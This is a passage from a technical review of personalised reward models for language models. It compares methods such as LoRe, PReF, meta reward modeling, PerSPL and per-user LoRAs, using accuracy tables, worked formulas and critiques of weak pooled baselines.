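| PersonalLLM, very different users | 9 | 86.3% / 86.4% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
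| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.2% / 93.1% | 96.0% / 96.1% |
| TL;DR | 50 | 60.0% / 60.0% | 65.0% / 66.2% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 64.0% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users are built in a way that suits LoRe, or any other linear head. The comparisons are also easy, because each one pairs the answer the user scores highest for a prompt with the one they score lowest.

The other two datasets contain real people's choices. For TL;DR, Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons and used half of them as seen users, with 100 training comparisons each. For PRISM, they had 643 seen and 643 unseen users. A gain of ten percentage points for unseen PRISM users is surprisingly large, because fewer than four comparisons per person reveal very little about anyone's taste.

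*One Adapts to Any* reports a later test of LoRe on PRISM, again with features from the first version of Skywork-Reward, that did not reproduce this gain. LoRe reached 63.1% for unseen users, about one point less than the pooled model. On TL;DR with 100 comparisons per seen user, LoRe scored 68.6% and the pooled model 67.8%, so the gain fell from 6.2 points to 0.8.

The pooled model's score changed most on TL;DR, rising from 60.0% in the first paper to 67.8% in the second. The data may explain part of this difference, since Skywork-Reward scored about five points higher in the second paper even without further training. The two groups probably prepared the texts differently or used different releases of the model. Their results still show that a weak pooled baseline can easily make personal weights look more beneficial than they are.

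### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A new user's weights are easier to estimate if developers can choose the comparisons. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) do this in their method, PReF, described in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Like LoRe, PReF combines a few shared reward functions, called base functions, using a weight vector λ_u for each user. Unlike LoRe's weights, these can be negative, so one base function can serve both people who like formal answers and people who dislike them. Shenfeld and colleagues used eight base functions on one dataset and six on another. They built the functions by adding a linear layer to Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They do not state whether they trained the language model or only the linear layer.

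The method is called personalization via reward factorization because it splits a large table into two small ones. In the example below, the large table has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Each entry is the user's reward for the first answer minus their reward for the second.

| User | Weight | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
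| C | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A single base function with differences of 2, −1 and 1 fits all nine entries. If user C's entry for the third pair were missing, we could calculate it by multiplying C's weight, found from the first two pairs, by the base function's difference on the third pair, found from A's and B's entries. The solution is not unique, since doubling all the weights and halving the base function gives the same table.

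In practice, researchers observe only which answer each user chose. Shenfeld and colleagues first factorise the table of choices by singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large matrix as a product of thin ones. They then fit the base functions and weights together using the Bradley-Terry model, starting from this rough solution and penalising large weights. Without the first step, results varied much more between training runs.

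This procedure needs many users to judge the same pairs. PRISM participants rarely did, so Shenfeld and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o use the participants' survey answers to simulate 50 people's choices for each pair. LoRe does not need this overlap, because it fits everything directly to individual comparisons.

For a new user, PReF freezes the base functions and estimates λ_u after every choice. It keeps a matrix H that records how much the earlier comparisons have revealed about each direction in the space of weights:

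H = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) δ_s δ_sᵀ + βI

Here δ_s is the difference between the two answers' base scores in comparison s, p_s is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first answer, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The user next compares the pair with the largest √(δᵀH⁻¹δ), which measures the remaining uncertainty in the predicted reward difference.

Suppose there are two base functions, β is 0.5, and the user has judged four pairs that differed by 1 on the first function and not at all on the second. If the predictions were close to 50%, each comparison adds 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of H, which rises to 1.5, while the second stays at 0.5. Another pair of the same kind would have an uncertainty of 0.82, compared with 1.41 for a pair that differed by 1 on only the second function, so PReF would ask about the latter. Because each addition is scaled by p(1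 − p), a choice the model could predict with 95% confidence adds only a fifth as much as an even one.

PReF can also generate the pair to compare, by steering one answer towards the most uncertain direction and the other away from it. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen by this rule worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The rule doesn't change the size of the head, and developers could apply it to any linear head on frozen features.

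### The human evaluation of PReF

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers and report individual results for 25. The volunteers were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each judged 30 pairs of answers. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the person's weights. The other 15 used random prompts and compared a personalised answer with a default one from GPT-4o. Volunteers were not told when the first set ended. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The abstract mentions ten responses per user, but this result used 15.

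Some volunteers chose the personalised answer nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent. If the confidence interval treats each volunteer as one observation, it implies that their individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, compared with about 12 from chance alone with 15 comparisons each. The base functions came from simulated users who differed in only seven respects, such as length, formality and humour, so they may have missed what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

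It is also unclear how much of the 67% came from the personal weights. Shenfeld and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated many revisions of the default answer, each in a style defined by two random traits, and used the person's estimated rewards to select one. The personalised answer had therefore always been revised and selected, while the default answer had not. A pooled reward model choosing from the same revisions might also have beaten the default. Comparing its choices with the personalised ones would have isolated the effect of personalisation, but the study did not do this.

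The default answers were not typical of GPT-4o, because the prompt asked for a single paragraph that was not too long. The evaluation shows that some people preferred the results of the whole procedure after only 15 comparisons, but it did not measure how accurately PReF predicted their choices between two given answers.

### Learning a good starting point

LoRe and PReF fit a new user's weights without using those of earlier users, so they, like RFM, may do worse than a pooled model after only a few comparisons. Meta reward modeling (MRM), the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns starting weights that suit many people and need only a small adjustment for each one. Its trunk is again a frozen Skywork-Reward model, with two shared base reward functions on top.

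Training imitates the arrival of new users:

1. MRM divides each seen user's comparisons into a support set with 10% of them and a query set with the other 90%.
2. In the inner loop, it starts from the shared weights w_0 and takes one gradient step on the support set. This gives the user's weights w_u.
3. In the outer loop, it measures the loss of w_u on the query set, then changes w_0 and the base functions to reduce this loss across users.

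With step sizes α and β, and before any reweighting of users, the two updates to the weights are

w_u = w_0 − α∇L_u(w_0, support set)

w_0 ← w_0 − β∇ Σ_u L_u(w_u, query set)

Suppose w_0 is (1, 0.5) and a user has only one support comparison, in which the preferred answer scores 1 lower than the other answer on the first base function and 2 higher on the second. The reward difference is −1 + 1 = 0, so the model gives the user's choice a probability of 0.5. With α = 0.4, the inner step moves the weights by 0.4 × 0.5 × (−1, 2), to (0.8, 0.9). The reward difference is now 1 and the probability 0.73. The outer loop tests how well these new weights predict the user's other choices. It thus optimizes the starting weights for how well they work after the step, and these may differ from the weights that work best without it.

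With the same version of Skywork-Reward as the baselines, MRM scored 64.9% for unseen PRISM users, and the pooled model scored 64.2%. On TL;DR with 100 comparisons per seen user, MRM scored 69.0% and the pooled model scored 67.8%. The paper's highest figures, 65.2% and 69.6%, come from a newer version of Skywork-Reward that the trained baselines did not use. Without any training on TL;DR, the newer version was about two points more accurate on that dataset than the old one.

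On PRISM, accuracy for unseen users fell to 63.1% when each user's weights started from scratch, and to 63.8% when a single small network replaced the base functions. The first drop shows that the starting weights matter. It does not show that adapting them to each user helps, because good starting weights also improve predictions for users whose weights never change.

Another result suggests that the personal step contributed little. Using two base functions instead of one improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. With a single base function, the personal weight multiplies every score by the same number, so it cannot change which answer scores higher unless the weight is negative. A direct test would measure accuracy on unseen users with w_0 and no inner step, but the ablations do not include it. The step size for PRISM was 0.001, so one step may hardly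 change the weights.

### Giving more weight to users who are hard to fit

If every user counts equally in the outer loop, the starting weights may suit the majority and fail people with unusual tastes. MRM therefore multiplies each user's query loss L_u by

sigmoid((L_u − τ) / γ)

The threshold τ depends on the losses of the users in the same training batch. In the main experiments, τ is the median of those losses, γ is 0.5, and each batch contains two users. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.3, the median is 0.6, and the weights are 0.65 and 0.35, so the user who is harder to fit counts almost twice as much. With only two users per batch, a user gets the larger weight just for being harder to fit than one other randomly chosen person. A high loss can also come from inconsistent choices, and the extra weight then makes the model fit noise.

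On PRISM, the reweighting raised the average accuracy for unseen users from 64.5% to 64.9%, and from 37.2% to 37.9% for the tenth of them with the lowest accuracy. *One Adapts to Any* treats these users' low accuracy as a sign that some people are much harder to model than others.

Chance could produce similar figures. Each PRISM user had only about three dialogues for testing. If these gave ten comparisons per user, and the model's true accuracy was 65% for everyone, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would average about 37%, the lowest fifth 44% and the lowest half 53%. MRM's reported values are 37.9%, 43.9% and 53.2%. Unless the test sets were considerably larger, these results are not evidence that a distinct group of users is hard to fit, or that reweighting helped them.

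### Pseudo-labels for answers nobody has compared

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements a user's few comparisons with answers that the user has never seen. It uses the same kind of head as LoRe, on frozen features from the newer version of Skywork-Reward. The added answers come from a large pool of single answers to various prompts, with no record of who liked them. The model predicts which of these answers each user would like, then trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels.

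Single answers create a problem that comparisons do not have. A model might score two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. Both rankings can be right, yet the better answer to the second prompt has a far lower score than the worse answer to the first. No single threshold could then separate liked from disliked answers. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty proportional to

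((r⁺ + r⁻) / 2)²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The penalty pulls the middle of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs in the example into 0.5 and −0.5.

Training then has four steps:

1. Fit V and the users' weights to the real comparisons, with the penalty.
2. For each user, fit a curve that never decreases and converts a score into the probability that the user chose an answer with that score.
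3. Score answers from the pool. Label an answer 1 if its probability is above a threshold such as 0.8, label it 0 if the probability is below 0.2, and leave out the rest.
4. Start again from random weights and train on both the comparisons and the pseudo-labels. Then refit the curves, replace the pseudo-labels and repeat.

For example, suppose a user's three preferred answers score 0.1, 0.8 and 1.2, and the three rejected ones score −0.9, −0.3 and 0.4. The only overlap is that the preferred answer at 0.1 scores below the rejected one at 0.4, so the curve is 0 up to −0.3, 0.5 from 0.1 to 0.4, and 1 from 0.8 upward. An answer from the pool scoring 0.9 gets the label 1, one scoring −0.5 gets 0, and one scoring 0.2 gets no label. The same answer may get a different label from another user's scores and curve.

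The pseudo-labels contain no new information from the user, but they can help the shared functions behave sensibly on many more texts than people have compared. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by training with and without pseudo-labels in four experiments. With the penalty in place, pseudo-labels raised accuracy for seen users by 0.5 to 1.8 points. For unseen users, the gain was between 0.0 and 0.6 points, and its confidence interval included zero in three of the four experiments. Without the penalty, pseudo-labels reduced accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points, so the harm from an uneven scale between prompts can far exceed the benefit of the extra data.

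The pool also has to resemble the texts in the comparisons. In a test on PersonalLLM with a fifth of the labels reversed, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the answers in the pool came from the same language models as those in the comparisons, but only 0.7 points when the whole pool came from two other models.

### The same frozen features for every method

Xu and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of these methods, because it held the trunk constant. They gave PerSPL, LoRe, MRM, Group Preference Optimization (GPO) and a pooled model the same 4,096 frozen features and the same preference comparisons, though only PerSPL also used the unlabelled pool. The table shows their accuracy for unseen users, averaged over five runs, and includes the original reward model without further training.

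| Method | PersonalLLM, 9 comparisons | HelpSteer2, 10 comparisons | Chatbot Arena, 12 comparisons | TL;DR, 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 82.4% | 67.4% | 76.9% | 64.6% |
| Pooled model | 89.0% | 63.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| GPO | 89.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| LoRe | 94.0% | 70.1% | 78.4% | 68.4% |
| MRM | 92.0% | 70.9% | 77.2% | 69.8% |
| PerSPL | 95.5% | 71.2% | 81.0% | 70.1% |

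The users in PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 are simulated. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of answers on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and Xu and colleagues defined each user as a set of weights on those ratings. Chatbot Arena and TL;DR contain real people's choices. The TL;DR column shows results from the experiment with 100 comparisons per seen user.

PerSPL had the highest average on every dataset, for both new and seen users. LoRe beat MRM on two of the four datasets and lost to it on the other two.

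The pseudo-labels explain little of PerSPL's lead over LoRe. Without them or the penalty on pair means, PerSPL still reached 69.7% for unseen TL;DR workers and 71.1% on HelpSteer2. This version had the same kind of head, the same features and the same comparisons as LoRe, so most of PerSPL's lead on these datasets must come from how Xu and colleagues trained it, including the learning rate, the training schedule and the number of basis rewards.

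The pooled model was again a weak baseline. On HelpSteer2, it was four points less accurate than the original reward model that supplied its features, and its results on every dataset varied by three to four points between runs. The original model is a safer reference, but training on TL;DR comparisons teaches a model both what makes a good summary and what each worker likes, so a gain over the original mixes the two effects. Separating them would require a well-trained pooled model that uses the same features.

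The Chatbot Arena test was also small, with 38 people and 571 test comparisons. PerSPL beat LoRe by 2.2 points over seen and unseen users together, or roughly a dozen comparisons. All five runs used the same people and changed only who was seen or unseen. The confidence interval across runs excludes zero, but it does not account for the possibility that a different group of people might have chosen differently.

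Another result makes PerSPL's advantage harder to explain. When Xu and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels on HelpSteer2, PerSPL's lead over MRM widened, reaching 6.7 points when half were reversed. At that level the labels are random and contain no information about anyone's preferences, so the lead must come from something else, perhaps from differences in how strongly each method fits noise.

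Bose and colleagues also tested VPL and PAL, but on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, which are far smaller than the eight-billion-weight model that produced the shared features. PAL was 12 points behind LoRe for unseen TL;DR workers, but the gap was 1.3 points when both methods used the same 4,096 features.

### Where more comparisons stop helping

The next table shows how results changed with the number of comparisons from each new user. The rows use different data and measures, so they show how each method improves but can't be used to judge which method is best. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

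| Method and data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF, simulated users with two traits each | 77% | 83% | 85% | – |
| VPL, same users | 78% | 80% | 80% | – |
| PAL, same users | 56% | 59% | 61% | – |
| PReF, simulated PRISM participants | 76.7% | 80.2% | – | – |
| PerSPL, HelpSteer2 | – | 65.5% | – | 66.0% |
| MRM, HelpSteer2 | – | 64.7% | – | 64.7% |

The PRISM row gives win rates against answers that were not personalised, as judged by a language model. Shenfeld and colleagues also label the first three rows as win rates, but in their text they describe the measure as the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well the rewards separate preferred from rejected answers. Whichever measure they used, PReF gained six points between five and ten comparisons but only two between ten and 20, while VPL did not improve after ten.

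In the HelpSteer2 test, PerSPL improved by half a point between ten and 50 comparisons, and MRM did not improve. Both figures appear to be averages over equal shares of seen and unseen users. Extra comparisons from unseen users cannot change the results for seen users, so PerSPL may have improved by about one point for unseen users.

Other experiments found gains from further comparisons. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe's accuracy for unseen users rose steadily on all their datasets as they added comparisons, while VPL's and PAL's hardly changed. *One Adapts to Any* reports steady improvement for every method tested this way, including VPL. The number of comparisons at which accuracy levels off therefore depends on the implementation and the data, so ten to 20 is only a rough guide for heads with a few weights.

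Accuracy can level off early while the user's weights are still imprecise. Suppose a LoRe model has two basis rewards, and p is the user's weight on the first. Suppose also that the two rewards give differences two points apart for each pair of responses, and that the user's choices are close to even. The standard error of p is then about 0.32 after ten comparisons and 0.14 after 50, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy can still level off because an error in p changes the prediction for a pair only if the predicted choice flips at a value between the estimated p and the true one. If the true p is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.4, the error doesn't change the prediction for a pair that flips at 0.25.

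More comparisons cannot capture preferences that the shared functions leave out. Adding functions could, but Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six functions with 40 comparisons per simulated PRISM participant. Methods that also adapt weights inside the trunk could express more preferences, but they need many more weights per user.

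## A shared trunk against a separate model for each user

Most of the gains described so far are over a pooled model, so they do not show that a shared trunk predicts better than separate models that each learn from one person's data. In studies that compare the two, sharing has usually done better. However, these studies define "separate" differently, and those on preferences trained a LoRA for each user instead of a full set of weights.

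### Classifiers for hate speech and emotions

Researchers compared the two designs on labels before they compared them on preferences. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used BERT-base, a small language model, to predict how individual annotators would label a text. For the separate models, they fine-tuned all the weights of one copy per annotator, using only that annotator's labels. For the shared trunk, they trained one copy on everybody's labels, with a linear head for each annotator.

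They tested both approaches on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators marked posts as hate speech or not. Each post received about three labels, and each annotator gave 4,807 labels on average. The table gives F1 scores for predicting individual annotators' labels and the majority's label. F1 combines the share of "hateful" predictions that were right with the share of hateful posts that the model found.

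| Model | F1, individual labels | F1, majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, trained on majority labels | – | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Separate model for each annotator | 60.9 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared encoder, heads with one output | 60.7 | 56.9 | 22.8 minutes |
| Shared encoder, heads with two outputs | 63.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The best shared model beat the separate models by 2.3 points on individual labels and took a seventh of the time to train. Davani and colleagues suggest that the separate models did worse because some annotators had supplied few labels.

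The two shared versions make this explanation less certain. One has a single output per annotator, and the other has two, for "hateful" and "not hateful". With two outputs, the prediction depends only on the difference between them, so both versions can represent the same predictions. Yet their scores differ by 2.6 points, slightly more than the gap between the separate models and the better shared version, so details of training mattered about as much as sharing did.

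The separate models may also have needed longer training. All the models made three passes through their data, but a separate model had about 3,800 posts on average, while the shared encoder had about 22,000. With equal batch sizes, the shared encoder received nearly six times as many updates.

Sharing saves time because the encoder processes each post once per pass, and all the heads use the result. Separate models process the post again for every annotator who labelled it. This repetition accounts for a factor of about three, and the rest of the difference may come from the overhead of preparing and running 18 models.

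Davani and colleagues also used the GoEmotions dataset, in which 82 annotators labelled Reddit posts for emotions. They compared the shared model only with a pooled one, so the results don't show how separate training would compare. The shared model predicted the majority's label better for two of six emotions. When they kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better for four, although the ranges of scores still overlapped. Only a few percent of the labels were positive for any one emotion, and some annotators had no positive examples, so even a small head had little to learn from.

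### Why labels are an imperfect guide to preferences

A head that predicts labels can use something that a reward model cannot. It gives the probability that annotator i calls a text hateful as

sigmoid(w_i · h + b_i)

where h contains the text's features and b_i measures how readily the annotator uses the label. Suppose two annotators have the same weights, a post has w · h = 2, and their values of b are −1 and −3. The first annotator calls the post hateful with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. The whole difference comes from one number, which is easy to learn from a modest number of labels.

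In a comparison between two answers, b_i appears in both scores and cancels, so knowing that a person is generally strict or lenient does not help a reward model predict which answer they prefer. Personal heads may have succeeded on hate speech partly by learning each person's strictness, and that part of the gain would not carry over to preferences.

Results on labels also vary a lot between datasets. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared individual classifiers with heads on a shared encoder, using 15 sets of sentiment, emotion and hate-speech labels, mostly in languages spoken in Africa. The shared encoder did better on nine sets and worse on six. They measured only how well the combined predictions matched the majority label, so the result is weak evidence about how well either method predicts individuals' labels.

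As a compromise, Belay and colleagues also grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained one classifier for each group. This beat a separate classifier for each annotator on 11 of the 15 datasets. Like Davani and colleagues, they blame uneven data for the weak individual classifiers. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, for example, one annotator supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676.

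### Individual reward models

The most direct evidence on preferences comes from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They trained a reward model for each user by fitting a separate rank-16 LoRA to Llama-2 7B. The strongest shared method they compared this with, from Li and colleagues, trains one network for everyone and adds a learned user embedding to the input. The comparison therefore tests sharing in general, and tests a shared trunk with personal heads only indirectly.

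The experiment used three datasets. The TL;DR data came from the five most active workers, and in PersonalLLM each of eight existing reward models served as a user. The third dataset, P-SOUPS, contains simulated users who differ in the expertise, amount of information and style they want from an answer. Each user has one of two opposite preferences on each dimension, and the experiment included six of these users. The table shows average pairwise accuracy.

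| Data | Comparisons | Pooled model | Separate LoRAs | Shared model with user embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 10,000 | 73% | 81% | 82% |
| PersonalLLM | 100,000 | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| TL;DR | 10,000 | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| TL;DR | 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| P-SOUPS | 1,000 | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS | 10,000 | 50% | 79% | 83% |
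| P-SOUPS | 50,000 | 49% | 80% | 86% |

With the most data, the shared trunk beat the separate LoRAs by two points on PersonalLLM and by six on TL;DR and P-SOUPS. With the least data, the two approaches were about equal on PersonalLLM and TL;DR, but the separate LoRAs led by 19 points on P-SOUPS.

It is unclear whether the numbers of comparisons are per user or totals for all users. For TL;DR they are almost certainly totals, because the least active of the five workers in Park and colleagues' experiment had only 5,373 training comparisons. If the P-SOUPS figures are also totals, 1,000 comparisons is about 167 per user.

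The P-SOUPS result at 1,000 comparisons is the opposite of what the argument for sharing implies, since pooling should help most when each person has supplied few comparisons. A likely reason is that these users disagree on almost every pair. Until the shared model learns embeddings that distinguish the users, their comparisons push its weights in opposite directions and mostly cancel. The method also trains the model partly to predict choices without knowing the user, which is nearly impossible on this dataset. A separate LoRA learns from one user's consistent preferences from the start.

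### How disagreement changes the result

Dong and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps more when users disagree more. At least some users disagreed on 100% of comparisons in P-SOUPS, 87% in PersonalLLM and 49% in TL;DR. With the most data, the separate LoRAs beat the pooled model by 31 points on P-SOUPS and 12 on PersonalLLM, but were two points worse on TL;DR.

The order changes with a stricter measure, the share of comparisons on which at least 30% of users differed from the majority. That share was 27% for TL;DR and only 16% for PersonalLLM, although PersonalLLM showed the larger gain. This is probably partly because one unusual user in PersonalLLM often dissented alone. With only three datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of disagreement from that of their other differences.

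On TL;DR, neither the pooled model nor the separate LoRAs learned the standard that the workers shared. Always following the majority would have matched each worker's choices 81% to 87% of the time, but the pooled model reached only 64% and the separate LoRAs 62%. An existing reward model scored 65% with no further training. Disagreement between workers was therefore not the main obstacle, and the experiment gives little evidence of how well either approach captures their remaining differences.

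The averages hide that sharing lowered accuracy for the unusual PersonalLLM user, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. For this user, the separate LoRA reached 71% accuracy, the shared model 57% and the pooled model 35%. Sharing raised average accuracy for the other seven users from 82% with separate LoRAs to 88%.

A shared trunk can still serve such an unusual user if it has the features that user cares about. Reversing every prediction of the pooled model would have been right 65% of the time for this user. A linear head on a shared trunk can do the same by giving the pooled score a negative weight, a single number that it can learn from very few comparisons. The shared model's 57% is therefore a weakness of that method or its training.

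### New users with little data

For new PersonalLLM users, Dong and colleagues compared methods with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per person. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's comparisons gave 71% to 73%, slightly below the pooled model's 74%. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which takes a user's comparisons as input and needs no further training, reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100. Individual models trained on the full data also reached 85%.

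This supports sharing when data is scarce, but the fine-tuning was very light. It lasted one pass, so with 30 comparisons the model had hardly any updates. In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues tried up to 100 passes when training on 1,000 comparisons. They did not train new individual models on 30 to 300 comparisons, which would have shown how much data a separate model needs to catch up.

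### Safety after personalisation

Training on personal preferences can also damage what a reward model already does well. Dong and colleagues took a reward model trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on each dataset. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The original model chose the safer answer 92% of the time and the better-reasoned answer 84% of the time.

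| Further training on | Safety, pooled | Safety, separate | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |

Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax" and put it at up to 20%. But the largest falls in safety, of 22 points on P-SOUPS, were in the pooled model and in a model with the user's ID in its prompt, which had failed to learn the users' differences. The individual models lost at most ten points. The damage therefore seems to come from further training on data that has little to do with safety, and contradictory data makes it worse. Personalisation may have reduced the loss, because each individual model learned from consistent choices.

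Dong and colleagues give no safety scores for the shared model with user embeddings, so the experiment does not show whether sharing protects safety better than separate training. Freezing a trunk would preserve its features, but a new personal head could still give little weight to those that matter for safety. They also scored only the reward models, and did not train a language model on these rewards to check whether its answers became less safe.

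### Eight numbers per user or a private LoRA

Later work reduced the personal part of a shared system much further. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) fitted eight numbers for each user and compared the result with OPPU, which trains a private LoRA of 4.19 million weights per user. Both methods used Llama-2 7B.

Their system, LINEUP, has a bank of 32 small LoRAs trained on other people's data. It works in two stages:

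1. The user's history selects candidates from the bank, and the current request determines how to mix four of them.
2. Shared matrices turn the user's eight numbers into a small correction to the hidden state, the list of numbers that passes between layers.

For a new user, LINEUP trains only the eight numbers, for ten steps. At 16 bits each, they take up 16 bytes, compared with 8.4 MB for the private LoRA. The shared part takes up 151 MB, so LINEUP needs less total storage than private LoRAs from the 17th user onwards.

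LINEUP scored better than OPPU on all six tasks, but none of them involves predicting which of two answers a person prefers. The tasks are tagging films, categorising news, predicting product ratings, and writing headlines, paper titles and tweets in the user's style. The closest to a reward model's task is predicting how many stars, from one to five, a user gave with a review. The average error was 0.152 stars for LINEUP and 0.181 for OPPU. Over the 112 ratings in the test, the total error was about 17 stars for LINEUP and 20 for OPPU. That difference is too small to settle the question, even though Sui and colleagues repeated the training three times.

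On film tags, LINEUP reached 64.5% accuracy and OPPU 61.9%. Without the eight numbers and their correction, LINEUP still reached 63.4%, so most of its lead came from using the user's history to choose suitable shared parts, which involves no training for that user. With candidates picked at random, accuracy fell to 49.7%.

Sui and colleagues also measured how much private LoRAs have in common. They took 32 output directions from one group of users' LoRAs and checked how much of other users' weight changes lay within them. On four tasks, these directions covered 54% to 68% of the changes, measured by the sum of squares, compared with 0.8% for random directions. This supports P-ShareLoRA's assumption that users can share the output side of their LoRAs. The remaining 32% to 46% lay outside the shared directions, although some of that may be noise from fitting each LoRA to one person's data.

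### Personal weights inside the network

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested a personal part that lies deeper in the network than a head. Their method, preference-aligned test-time training, changes one matrix W in every sixth layer when a user's comparisons arrive. For each comparison, the network computes a list of numbers k⁺ for the preferred answer and k⁻ for the rejected one, and changes the matrix by

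W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is a step size and v is a direction that all users share, derived from the weights that produce the final reward. The update is a step of gradient descent, but its gradient has such a simple formula that the network does not need backpropagation, the usual backward pass through the layers, to compute it. If only one layer is adapted and v equals the final reward weights, it changes the reward of a new answer with numbers k by

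η‖v‖² × (sum of all k⁺ − k⁻) · k

Suppose a user has made one comparison, in which k⁺ − k⁻ = (2, −1), and η‖v‖² = 0.5. An answer with k = (2, 0) gains 2 points and one with k = (0, 2) loses 1. If the user had preferred the other answer in that comparison, the answer with k = (2, 0) would lose 2 points and the one with k = (0, 2) would gain 1.

In this simplest case, the personal change amounts to a linear head, because it multiplies the features k by one vector per user. Unlike an ordinary head, the method reads features from several depths of the network. It also trains the whole trunk in advance so that this quick update works well.

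Wang and colleagues compared test-time training with Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which adjusts each user's few weights from a learned starting point. Both methods used language models with half a billion and one billion weights, and each user supplied four comparisons. Test-time training was more accurate on all three datasets, by 2.3 to 5.9 percentage points. On the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P with the smaller model, its accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 69.6% for MRM and 49.9% for a pooled model.

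An ablation suggests that the personal update caused most of the gain on that dataset. Replacing the update's preference objective with one designed for predicting text lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 50.1%. Another check reversed the user's earlier choices in a way that should also reverse the prediction. The prediction changed in 78% of cases with test-time training, but in only 14% when a model received the same comparisons in its prompt.

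The comparison with MRM may still give the new method an advantage. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of their trunk, whereas MRM was originally designed to fit its personal weights on frozen features. If they kept those features frozen in the comparison, part of the difference comes from training the trunk. All the users were also simulated, and both versions of UltraFeedback-P had the same types of user in training and testing. The result favours personal changes inside a shared network over a very small head, but neither method trains a separate model for each user.

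### The expected crossover

The usual argument predicts that sharing wins when a user has supplied few comparisons and that separate training can win later. A rough formula shows why. Leaving out constants and the cost of learning the trunk, the expected errors after n comparisons from user u are

shared trunk with a personal head: b_u + k/n

separate model: D/n

Here k is the number of weights in the head, and D measures how much the separate model has to learn from this user alone. The term b_u is the error that remains because the trunk cannot represent everything the user cares about. The two errors are equal when

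n = (D − k) / b_u

With k = 10, D = 200 and b_u = 0.1, the separate model overtakes the shared one at 1,900 comparisons. For a more unusual user with b_u = 0.5, it does so at 380. If the trunk represents the user's preferences perfectly, b_u is zero and the separate model never overtakes the shared one.

D is hard to calculate, but it is far smaller than the number of trainable weights because fine-tuning starts from a network that already represents much about text. On P-SOUPS, separate LoRAs with millions of weights reached 74% accuracy after training on perhaps 167 comparisons each. Starting the separate model from the shared one would make D smaller still, so unusual users would reach the crossover sooner.

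None of these studies finds the crossover. In the results of Dong and colleagues, the shared model improved relative to the separate models as data increased on all three datasets, and on P-SOUPS it went from behind them to ahead, the reverse of the crossover. One reason may be that a user embedding at the input can affect every layer, so b_u could be close to zero. The argument for a crossover applies more strongly to small heads, which restrict how users can differ.

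Sui and colleagues varied the length of users' histories on two tasks and found no crossover either. With one past example per user, LINEUP categorised 80.6% of news articles correctly and OPPU 79.3%. With full histories, which averaged 220 examples, the figures were 82.2% and 80.1%. OPPU's private LoRA fell slightly further behind as the data grew. This may be because of how OPPU was trained, or because LINEUP also uses the longer history to choose its shared parts.

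The idea that unusual users gain from separate training has more support. The clearest case is the PersonalLLM user who usually disagreed with the majority, although that is one simulated user. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) reports a similar pattern for judgements of argument quality. Models with a shared text encoder had the best average scores for individual annotators, but encoding the text separately for each annotator mattered in hard cases, where judgements varied.

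Existing data from the Gab Hate Corpus could show whether separate models catch up with the shared one as annotators supply more labels. Its annotators supplied 4,807 labels on average, with a standard deviation of 3,185. This variation makes it possible to compare each annotator's separate model with the shared one and plot the difference against the number of labels. Davani and colleagues report only averages over all annotators.

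### Full fine-tuning for each user

Of these experiments, only those on label classifiers include accuracy results for separate models with all their weights trained. Dong and colleagues used LoRA for their individual reward models, and Liu and colleagues did the same for the five TL;DR raters.

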